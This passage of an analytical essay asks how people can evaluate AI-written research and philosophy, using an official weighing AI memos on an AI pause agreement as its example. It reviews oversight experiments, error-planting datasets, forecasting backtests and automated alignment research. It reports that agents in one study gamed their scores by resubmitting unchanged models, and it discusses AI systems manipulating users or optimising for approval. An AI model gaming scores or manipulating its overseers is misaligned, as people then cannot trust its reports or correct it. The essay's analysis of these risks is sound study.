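The results look encouraging, but they come from only four people per task, after the researchers excluded a fifth person who did too well without help. An answer key replaced the experts, and participants saw the correct answer after each question, which would be impossible with conceptual questions. Even when the group's combined vote on an exam question was at maximum confidence, it was right only 81 per cent of the time.

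*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the data and found that people did worse on exam questions when they had more than one exchange with the model. This suggests that some of the success came from people answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answer to the rest. That strategy stops working once the model can correctly answer every question its users can.

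They then ran two experiments with questions that few participants could answer unaided, on law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language with strict grammar. The model answered three out of four questions correctly. In the first experiment, 192 people questioned the model and were 71 per cent accurate, less than if they had accepted all its answers. Reading arguments for both answers helped when the model was wrong but made no clear difference overall. In the second, 106 people spent about 20 minutes per question researching the model's answer online. Half also received a list of points to check, written by the model, and were 73 per cent accurate, compared with 74 per cent for the others. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong.

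Sandwiching in its original form needs experts but no answer key, so it could in principle work for conceptual questions. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) uses it for software. People without programming expertise direct a model, and an expert evaluation measures how close the result comes to what they wanted. In philosophy, students could rate critiques with a model's help, and researchers could compare their ratings with those of experts like Cooper and colleagues. But this comparison would count any mistake the experts share as correct, and it would stop being useful once models were better philosophers than the experts.

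### Planting mistakes

Researchers can also add errors to a good text, so that they know exactly what is wrong with it. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) presents five datasets of solutions with known errors. For 95 problems in mathematics, science and finance, GPT-4 inserted a mistake into a correct solution, and the researchers checked it. For 191 very hard science questions, specialists edited most of the flawed solutions to make them more likely to fool a non-expert. In other datasets, experts marked mistakes that models had made on their own.

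The researchers tested separately whether evaluators could tell that something was wrong and whether they could say what it was. The table shows the human experts' results. An AI judge decided whether an expert's description of an error matched the one on record.

| Material | Correct verdict | Error correctly named |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to hard medical questions | 58% | 34% |
| Legal arguments, sentence by sentence | 90% | 59% |
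| Arguments about Lojban grammar, sentence by sentence | 92% | 87% |
| Explanations of whether a program works | 92% | 60% |
| The same, with a correct verdict but faulty reasons | not tested | 26% |

The last row is the most relevant to the pause memos, because a memo can reach a sensible conclusion by bad reasoning. Experts rarely named the recorded error in such cases. They may have missed it or disagreed about which flaw mattered. Models showed a similar gap. On the science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as the leading models at spotting flawed solutions but much worse at saying what was wrong. A test that checks only verdicts could therefore reward a judge that rejects bad memos for the wrong reasons.

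Even in medicine, the answer key was sometimes doubtful. On 97 of 319 questions, neither of the two clinicians who reviewed the question chose the official answer, and the researchers excluded these questions from their results.

The official could plant mistakes in copies of a good memo, for example by misdescribing the inspections or claiming that a missile treaty achieved something it did not. A useful score should be lower for these copies. The official could also delete the paragraph that answers the strongest objection to test whether the score detects omissions, but this only works for objections that somebody has already thought of. Altering a memo doesn't provide a test for disputed values, because changing it to say that a permanent halt would not be a catastrophe makes it different, but not clearly worse. Recchia and colleagues add that planted errors may not resemble the ones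 a deceptive model would make.

### Waiting for the outcome

Forecasts avoid several of these problems because the answer is unknown when the forecast is made but becomes known later. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, had people and language models predict which of 30 technology projects on Kickstarter would raise the most money. The projects had launched after the models' training data ended and were still raising money. Each model made 870 comparisons, covering every pair of projects once in each order. The researchers posted the predictions online before the results were known.

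| Forecaster | Rank correlation with money raised |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 |
| Best of three investors with MBA training | 0.45 |
| 346 managers, combined | 0.19 |
| Worst of the three investors | 0.04 |

Gemini put 79 per cent of the pairs in the right order, and the best investor 67 per cent. With only 30 projects, that gap could be luck (*p* = 0.063), but the gap between Gemini and the managers almost certainly is not. A second sample of 26 projects was used to test only models. The correlations were somewhat lower, and the models ranked in a moderately similar order.

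Which forecaster was better also depended on the purpose. The best investor was better at ordering the whole list, but the managers found more of the few big successes. The five projects that the managers ranked highest raised 85 per cent as much as the actual top five, while the investor's five raised 50 per cent as much.

This is good evidence that models can make some strategic judgements better than experienced people. But the outcomes were known within weeks, and no competitor or government reacted to the predictions. Csaszar and colleagues accept that Kickstarter may suit pattern-based prediction better than other strategic problems do. The effects of a pause agreement would unfold over years and depend on how rivals responded.

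The study also tested forecasts, whereas the official wants to score arguments. To test a score for arguments, the official could have models write a memo with each forecast, score the memos before the outcomes are known, and check whether the forecasts with high-scoring memos came true more often. This would take many memos, because a well-argued forecast can turn out wrong by chance. If well-argued forecasts came true 70 per cent of the time and badly argued ones 60 per cent, the official would need about 350 of each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

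### Models that know only the past

Forecasts of past events could be checked much sooner than forecasts of future ones, but only if the models had no information about the outcomes. Developers usually publish a cutoff date for a model's training data, but *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that the real cutoff can be a few months later. Asking a model to ignore the outcomes is no substitute. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tried this with nine models and 470 resolved forecasting questions, and the models did not forecast as they would have without information about the outcomes.

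A more thorough solution is to train a model only on old text, then grade it on what people learned later, an approach Carlsmith mentions for long-range forecasts. *AI Like It's 1930* (Bilder, 2025) proposed using only material from before 1930 and testing whether the model could help researchers recreate later breakthroughs. The forum post *A method for empirical back-testing of AI's ability to self-improve* suggested a 2016 cutoff for the training text and asking the model for new AI designs, to see whether it would come up with the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

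*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes one such model and tests it for leaks of later information, using 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. Descriptions of events after the cutoff were generally harder for this model and similar ones to predict, as they should be. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) takes a cheaper approach. It lets current models search only older papers and compares the research questions they propose with what scientists did next. The models may still have learned the contents of the later papers in training, a threat the paper describes as unsolved.

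A model trained only on text up to 1913 could write a memo on whether a naval agreement between Britain and Germany would prevent a war. Historians could check many of its claims, because they have since read both governments' secret papers. But they couldn't say for certain what would have happened if the two countries had reached an agreement.

On moral questions, the later answer would be whatever people came to believe. The forum post concedes that people are probably wrong about some things and that the test builds in their mistakes. A model could do well by predicting how opinion would change, whether or not the change was an improvement.

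### Agreement between different measures

If no single stand-in for the answer is adequate, the official could check whether several measures agree. The UK's Metascience Unit, a government team that studies how research works, plans something similar for research in general. According to Research Agenda's *The metascience unit sets out its thinking on AI-powered research evaluation* (2026), the unit wants a "basket of indicators" for qualities such as novelty and rigour, each validated separately. One of its projects will examine whether automated assessment is less justified in the arts and humanities.

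Agreement between measures is reassuring only if they would fail in different ways. Csaszar and colleagues cite an earlier study in which language models' ratings of startup pitches correlated at 0.52 with venture capitalists' ratings. They point out that without outcome data, such agreement could come from shared biases.

Two measures of quality can agree because they share a bias. Suppose that 30 per cent of the variation in two AI judges' scores comes from the quality of the memos, 40 per cent from a shared bias towards polished prose, which is unrelated to quality, and 30 per cent from independent noise. The judges' scores then have a correlation of 0.70. Suppose also that a third measure is unaffected by polish, with 30 per cent of its variation coming from quality and the rest from independent noise. It tracks quality as well as either judge, but its correlation with each of them is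 only 0.30. An official who kept only the two measures that agreed would discard the one that could have revealed the judges' bias.

In the Kickstarter study, disagreement did turn out to be a warning sign. Most of the GPT-5 models ranked the projects very similarly, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.97. The smallest, GPT-5 Nano, correlated at only 0.44 to 0.65 with the others, and its forecasts were substantially worse. But the researchers needed the outcomes to know that GPT-5 Nano, rather than the models it disagreed with, was less accurate.

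### From checkable to uncheckable questions

All these designs rely on the inference that a method which works where people can check it will also work where they can't. So does a plan by the researcher Carl Shulman, which Bentham's Bulldog describes in *Can AI do philosophy?* Developers would build several AI systems that reason in different ways, for example by giving different weight to intuitions or to simple theories. They would see which did best in mathematics, science and forecasting, then trust its answers in philosophy. The official could choose a scoring method in the same way.

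The main argument for inferring reliability on uncheckable questions from success on checkable ones is that people seem to have made this inference successfully. Evolution didn't select anyone for philosophical ability, but people who could reason well about practical matters also turned out to know some things they can't verify, such as that the universe did not begin five minutes ago. The argument is reasonable for easy cases but weaker for disputed ones, because nobody has an answer key to show that people who reason well about physics also tend to be right about ethics.

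Bentham's Bulldog also gives the main objection. Good reasoning in science may mostly consist of finding simple theories that fit the data, while ethics may depend on starting with the right intuitions. A system could then have an excellent record on checkable questions and still get ethics wrong.

A scoring method that works in one subject may not work in another if conditions change, such as how errors arise. A mistake in a proof breaks a rule, but a philosophical argument can give a consideration too much weight without breaking any rule. Qiu and colleagues found that peer prediction scores tracked accuracy much less well in the humanities than in science and mathematics. In *FindTheFlaws*, OpenAI's o3-mini was among the best models on most of the datasets but did unusually badly on legal arguments, probably the dataset closest to a pause memo.

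Even between checkable tasks, skill doesn't always carry over. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) measured how much of the models' shortfall came from missing knowledge and how much remained when they had the relevant earlier findings. For GPT-5.4's predictions about timing, the shortfall from missing knowledge was 0.07 and the remaining shortfall was 0.44. The Kickstarter results were more encouraging. Across 19 models, scores on Humanity's Last Exam explained 32 per cent of the variation in forecasting success, though scores on a test of broad academic knowledge explained only 4 per cent.

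The participants would also have to be no more alike on conceptual questions than on the test questions. Researchers can only partly check this. They can measure how often models give the same answer about a pause agreement, but they can't tell how many of those shared answers are mistakes without knowing the correct answers.

The evidence available to the judge also matters. Debate helped most when debaters could quote from a text hidden from the judge. In Bowman and colleagues' study, participants checked the model's claims by searching the story for a quotation or keyword, and they found the model less helpful on questions of interpretation. A judge assessing an argument about whether future lives matter has no such text to search.

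The official can partly test the inference itself, for example by choosing the best scoring method using only mathematics and science, then checking whether it is still the best on legal arguments, forecasts and finally critiques that experts have rated. If it is still the best each time, the official has some reason to expect the same on the pause memos. The official would know not to trust it if it lost its lead as soon as the subject changed. But the last test uses experts' ratings as the standard, so a method that had learned to repeat the experts' shared mistakes would pass.

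## Can such research be handed to AI before its quality can be measured?

The official can get a memo on the pause agreement from a language model within minutes, and may have to advise a minister within weeks. A well-tested way to score such memos is unlikely to exist by then. AI companies are in a similar position. They already use AI systems for some safety research and may soon hand over much more of it.

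### Research with a score

AI agents can do useful safety research when they have a clear score to improve. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train small language models out of ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, wrote up a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one chip and shared the result with the others.

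For each fault, the agents tried to improve a model's results on three to five public tests. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved on each test:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

A model that rises from 0.40 to 0.70 has closed half the gap to a perfect score of 1. The overall score was the geometric mean of the fractions closed on each test, so a method that made no progress on one test scored zero overall. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly reduced a model's general abilities, and they kept one more test hidden from the agents.

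For all ten faults, the agents' best method beat the untrained model on the hidden test. The researchers also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, in an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the human researchers closed 20 per cent. The comparison favours the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

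The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to get another chance at a high score. A hidden test helps researchers catch lucky results, but the official has no such test for memos. If a model writes 150 equally good memos and an AI judge's ratings of them vary at random, the top memo will typically score about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, and the official can't tell that it is no better than the rest.

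Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. In their study, people had already decided which faults mattered and how to measure them. Those decisions are closer to conceptual research, and models have done little better than chance at a related task, choosing between safety proposals.

### Starting with what people can check

Carlsmith wants developers to automate alignment research before they build superintelligence. He worries that AI systems will speed up the development of more powerful AI while safety research still depends on people, who are slow and few. The first step he wants is to build AI systems that can safely do alignment research as well as the best human experts. He argues that this can't be harder than building a safe superintelligence. If people could build a safe superintelligence without help, they could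 build these research systems first and then work much faster.

The plan begins with experiments, because people have a good record of judging experimental science. Developers would then use the new AI labour to find better ways of judging conceptual research. For example, AI researchers could run large numbers of experiments on debate, or study how models behave when they move from tasks people can check to tasks they can't.

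Carlsmith also recommends checking both a piece of research and how it was produced. The official could ask how the developer trained the model, how the model behaves on similar questions with known answers, and what its internal activity shows. A scientist similarly trusts a colleague's report partly because the colleague seems to be trying to get things right, but there is much less evidence of this kind about a language model.

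Business strategy and cancer research are also hard to evaluate, so companies have strong commercial reasons to look for better ways to evaluate such work. Carlsmith finds this only partly reassuring, because the solutions might come too late for alignment and might not work for its most philosophical parts.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* gives a reason to doubt that developers can keep the checkable work separate from the rest. An agent that tests a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviour to look for, how to build the test and what an ambiguous result means. Training on easier tasks doesn't avoid these judgements. For example, a developer could train a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, but this would help it design better tests only if the existing ones measure honesty.

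Carlsmith accepts that someone has to combine the evidence into an overall judgement of safety, and that this is partly conceptual work. He is cautiously optimistic that the first stage won't require major conceptual advances that nobody can test. If he is wrong, developers will need AI help with conceptual research before they have learned how to evaluate it.

### Ability and inclination

In his later essay on philosophy, Carlsmith predicts that sufficiently advanced AI systems will be able to do philosophy that people would endorse on reflection, because a system that is better than people at everything will be better at this too. He thinks it is harder to make the system actually reason that way. He calls such philosophy "human-like" because some questions may have no objectively correct answer. For example, there may be no single right way to extend people's moral views to medical experiments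 on pigs, but people still care how an AI system does it.

His main example is manipulation. An AI system that can predict people's reactions very accurately will constantly have to decide which ways of influencing them are acceptable. It can't always ask, because the situation may be too complicated to explain, there may be no time, or the wording of the question may determine the answer. The official could face a mild version of this problem. A model might predict that the official will support the pause if the memo opens with the dangers of AI, and oppose it if it opens with the costs of delay. Both versions could be accurate, so checking the facts would not reveal the manipulation.

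Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI safety and philosophy for many years, is less confident that the ability will arrive in time. *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* compares philosophy with the hands in early AI-generated images. The image generators were good at many things but often drew hands with four or six fingers. Future AI systems could likewise be excellent at science and technology but bad at philosophy.

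Dai also thinks that people know very little about what makes philosophy go well. *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* describes philosophy as trying to answer confusing questions, or questions for which people have no established method. Chemists broadly agree on their methods, so developers can train a model to follow them. Without such agreement in philosophy, developers would have to train the model on examples and hope that it learned what makes some of them good.

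Carlsmith suggests several ways to make progress without a full theory of philosophy:

- collect excellent examples of philosophical reasoning, especially about practical decisions;
- train models in related skills, such as logic and forecasting;
- have top philosophers grade the results, with help from AI systems;
- let models reflect on their own views in a contained setting and study where they end up;
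- examine their internal reasoning.

Dai argued in a comment on Carlsmith's essay that it underestimates the difficulties. Human feedback is slow and expensive, and philosophy has nothing more trustworthy to check it against. Relying on human judgement is also unsafe when a superhuman system is optimising for human approval. A model might also seem philosophically competent while lacking something important.

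The evidence on ability is mixed. Models have quickly improved at grading philosophical critiques, as Carlsmith would expect. But a critique is a short text about someone else's argument, so a model could do well on these tests and still have the weakness that Dai describes.

### Is good philosophy easier to recognise than to write?

Many people can tell that Derek Parfit was an excellent philosopher, but few could write philosophy as good as his. Bentham's Bulldog proposes to use this gap between recognizing good philosophy and writing it to build an "escalating ladder". Philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, whatever conclusions they reach. Developers use the grades to produce a system somewhat better than the philosophers. That system then grades the next one, and so on.

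The ladder works only if every grader can recognise work that is better than its own. Suppose each round has a 5 per cent chance of introducing a flaw that all later graders share. After ten rounds, the chance of at least one such flaw is 40 per cent. Fin Moorhouse, who interviews researchers for the organisation Forethought, doubts that this kind of repeated self-evaluation works well enough. Bentham's Bulldog also concedes that the best possible Kantian and the best possible utilitarian might reason equally well, in which case the graders would never choose between them.

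In a comment objecting to Carlsmith, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that people can easily confirm a gap in a piece of work but can't confirm that it has none. Models have sometimes failed to mention a serious conceptual confusion in work he showed them. A developer who rewards a model for finding real gaps still won't know how many gaps it misses.

Another commenter suggested two lower standards that a model could meet instead. It could raise every problem it knows about, or it could miss only slightly more problems than human researchers do. Wentworth replied that the plan would still depend on an assumption nobody can verify. Carlsmith answered that the same is true when a company asks an AI system for a better model design. Nobody can prove that the system has suggested the best design, but the company can measure whether the design works.

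Carlsmith's comparison holds for research whose results people can test, but it is less convincing for the pause memo. A company can miss a better design and still have one that works, whereas a memo may recommend the wrong policy if it leaves out one decisive objection.

The official could at least estimate how much reviewers miss. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 gaps in a memo and another finds 10, with 6 on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the gaps that the first found. If the reviewers work independently and all gaps are equally easy to find, the second reviewer's 10 gaps are probably about half of the total, so there are about 20. Together they found 16, which leaves about 4 that neither noticed.

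This estimate is too low if the reviewers have the same blind spots, so two copies of one language model would be a particularly bad choice. Ten more gaps that neither reviewer could notice would leave both lists unchanged, and the official would still calculate that only 4 were missing.

### Recording every premise

Some philosophers want to use AI on a large scale without waiting for better ways to evaluate it. Strohmaier expects AI systems to drive a significant share of philosophical research, partly because questions in one area often depend on questions in others. A problem in metaphysics may depend on the meaning of a word or on a result in physics. AI agents can search the debates in all these areas, translate published theories into formal statements and look for counterexamples.

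Strohmaier is most hopeful about fields such as decision theory and formal epistemology, where a computer can check some of the results. In less formal fields, he expects AI systems to map which positions a person could rationally hold after considering thousands of arguments. Such a map could show the official that some views of the pause agreement are untenable, but several would probably remain tenable.

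*Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay, 2026) describes Pensatura, a working prototype that Clay and Caleb Ontiveros are developing to give decision-makers philosophical advice quickly. It already processes about 2 billion tokens a day. It might address, for example, how much authority an AI company should give to a research system that helped design its own tests.

Pensatura keeps a record of its arguments. Each entry contains the premises and a separate claim about how they support the conclusion. That claim can have its own reasons and objections. The record also includes the sources for each interpretation of a philosopher, along with rival interpretations. If the system has translated an argument into formal logic, it can use Lean, a program that checks proofs, to confirm that the conclusion follows from the premises.

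Suppose the record contains this argument about the pause agreement:

- The draft does not let inspectors into rented data centres.
- If inspectors can't enter rented data centres, a company can train a model in secret.
- If a company can train a model in secret, the agreement will not lower the risk of catastrophe.
- Therefore, the agreement will not lower the risk of catastrophe.

| What the official needs to know | How to check it |
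|---|---|
| Does the conclusion follow from the premises? | Run Lean |
| Does the draft exclude rented data centres? | Read the draft |
| Could a company train there in secret? | Ask engineers or run a trial inspection |
| Would secret training cancel the whole benefit? | Judgement |
| Does the formal version mean what the memo meant? | Judgement |
| Is an important consideration missing? | Judgement, with no way to confirm that the answer is no |

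Lean can also accept a bad argument if a word changes meaning between premises. In the second premise, "a model" could be a small one that fits in a single rented building, but the third premise is plausible only for a model powerful enough to be dangerous. If the formal version uses the same symbol for both, the proof is valid even though the original argument is invalid.

Most strategic arguments fall short of proof. A memo might argue, for example, that inspections make cheating less attractive and so somewhat reduce the risk. A record like Pensatura's can make that step explicit, so a critic knows exactly what to attack. Pensatura also has tools for assessing probabilities, but somebody still has to judge whether the probabilities are reasonable.

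A permanent record would be very useful when someone finds a mistake. If the draft turns out to let inspectors into rented data centres, the official could look up every conclusion that relied on the first premise. However, reusing earlier work also spreads undetected mistakes. A hundred later analyses could all rest on one bad interpretation, so their agreement would not be evidence that the interpretation was right.

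Clay asks philosophers to help work out what would make Pensatura's philosophy a success, so he and Ontiveros are building the system while looking for a standard of quality. Weinberg, who edits the site that published the post, finds the project interesting but doubts that philosophy is mainly about producing answers.

### Are human experts a good enough standard?

Ozzie Gooen, who develops software for analysing decisions, argues that AI systems don't have to be very good to give better strategic advice than the people who give it now. *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals* points out that the most popular public intellectuals are arguably better at marketing than at research. Most business executives spend less than a fifth of their time on high-level strategy, so companies probably don't choose them mainly for their strategic insight.

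Gooen also argues that AI systems can become good at things that people cannot fully check. Models have learned to write simpler and more maintainable code, although no test measures those qualities perfectly. For strategy, Gooen suggests testing whether a model can forecast events, win complex strategy games and predict what particular experts would conclude after careful thought. Lighter checks include looking for contradictions and comparing the answers of larger and smaller models.

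If an official's only alternative is a mediocre consultant, an imperfect AI memo may well be the better choice. But even a low standard requires some evidence that the model meets it. Winning a strategy game is only weak evidence, because the game has fixed rules and a clear winner. Predicting experts' judgments is also a limited test, because a model can do it perfectly by learning the experts' mistakes.

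A comment under Gooen's post suggests waiting ten years and then asking a more trusted AI system to rate today's strategies. This could give a model an incentive to write strategies that will hold up rather than ones that sound convincing now. The later system could also use ten years of events that the original model could not have seen. But somebody would still have to decide whether to trust the later system's judgement, and the ten years might provide no new evidence on questions of value.

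Human experts are a more doubtful standard in philosophy than in strategy. Dai points out that philosophers disagree so much, even within one tradition, that many must be wrong. Developers would have to impose their own tradition on everyone else or somehow reproduce the whole range of human philosophies, and Dai finds neither option acceptable. Another commenter argued that bad ideas survive in philosophy because no experiment forces anyone to abandon them. People who hold those ideas can then rise in the profession and appoint others who agree with them.

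Carlsmith's standard is what people would endorse on reflection, which allows for today's philosophers to be wrong about a great deal. But nobody can observe what people would endorse after ideal reflection, so in practice developers would have to rely on the judgement of existing experts, including their mistakes.

### Would anyone notice mistakes in time?

Carlsmith observes that people get philosophical questions wrong all the time without disaster, and that a mistake is disastrous only if it sends humanity permanently in the wrong direction. He would therefore postpone some of the hardest questions, such as how to govern the settlement of space, until better AI systems can help. Manipulation is more urgent because the systems that help with this work could already be manipulating their users.

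Gooen expects trust to grow gradually, as it has with self-driving technology, which began with simple driver assistance. People would first use AI systems for research and fact-checking, learn where they fail, and rely on them for more as they improve. This works if people can see the failures. A driver soon notices when a car drifts out of its lane, but a government could follow a mistaken theory of deterrence for decades without finding out.

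Dai fears that by the time people noticed AI systems were weak at philosophy, the systems would be ahead of humans in most other areas and it would be too late to stop. One safeguard would be for the systems to recognise that they were bad at philosophy and understand why this made it dangerous to continue. Dai expects them to lack this insight by default, but thinks it might be somewhat easier to give them than philosophical competence.

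Mistakes can also be hard to notice because they arise only when someone combines the evidence. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* gives the example of ten AI-written papers that all suggest the next model is safe. Suppose a company initially puts the chance that the model is unsafe at 50 per cent, and each paper alone would double the odds that it is safe. If the papers are independent, the odds of safety become 1,024 to 1, and the chance that the model is unsafe falls to about 0.1 per cent.

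Now suppose that all ten papers rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that there is a 20 per cent chance the theory is wrong, which would make the papers worthless. The chance that the model is unsafe is then about 10 per cent (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.001). That is about a hundred times the 0.1 per cent chance if the theory is right, even though a reviewer might find nothing wrong with any single paper.

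Science usually corrects such mistakes in the end. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905 led physicists to abandon the idea. But a company that wrongly concludes a dangerous model is safe might release it long before anyone corrects the mistake.

The official can therefore rely more freely on AI memos for decisions where a mistake would show up quickly and could be reversed, such as choosing an inspection schedule to try for six months. But if the official rejected the pause agreement because of a flawed memo and a catastrophe followed, it would be too late to sign.
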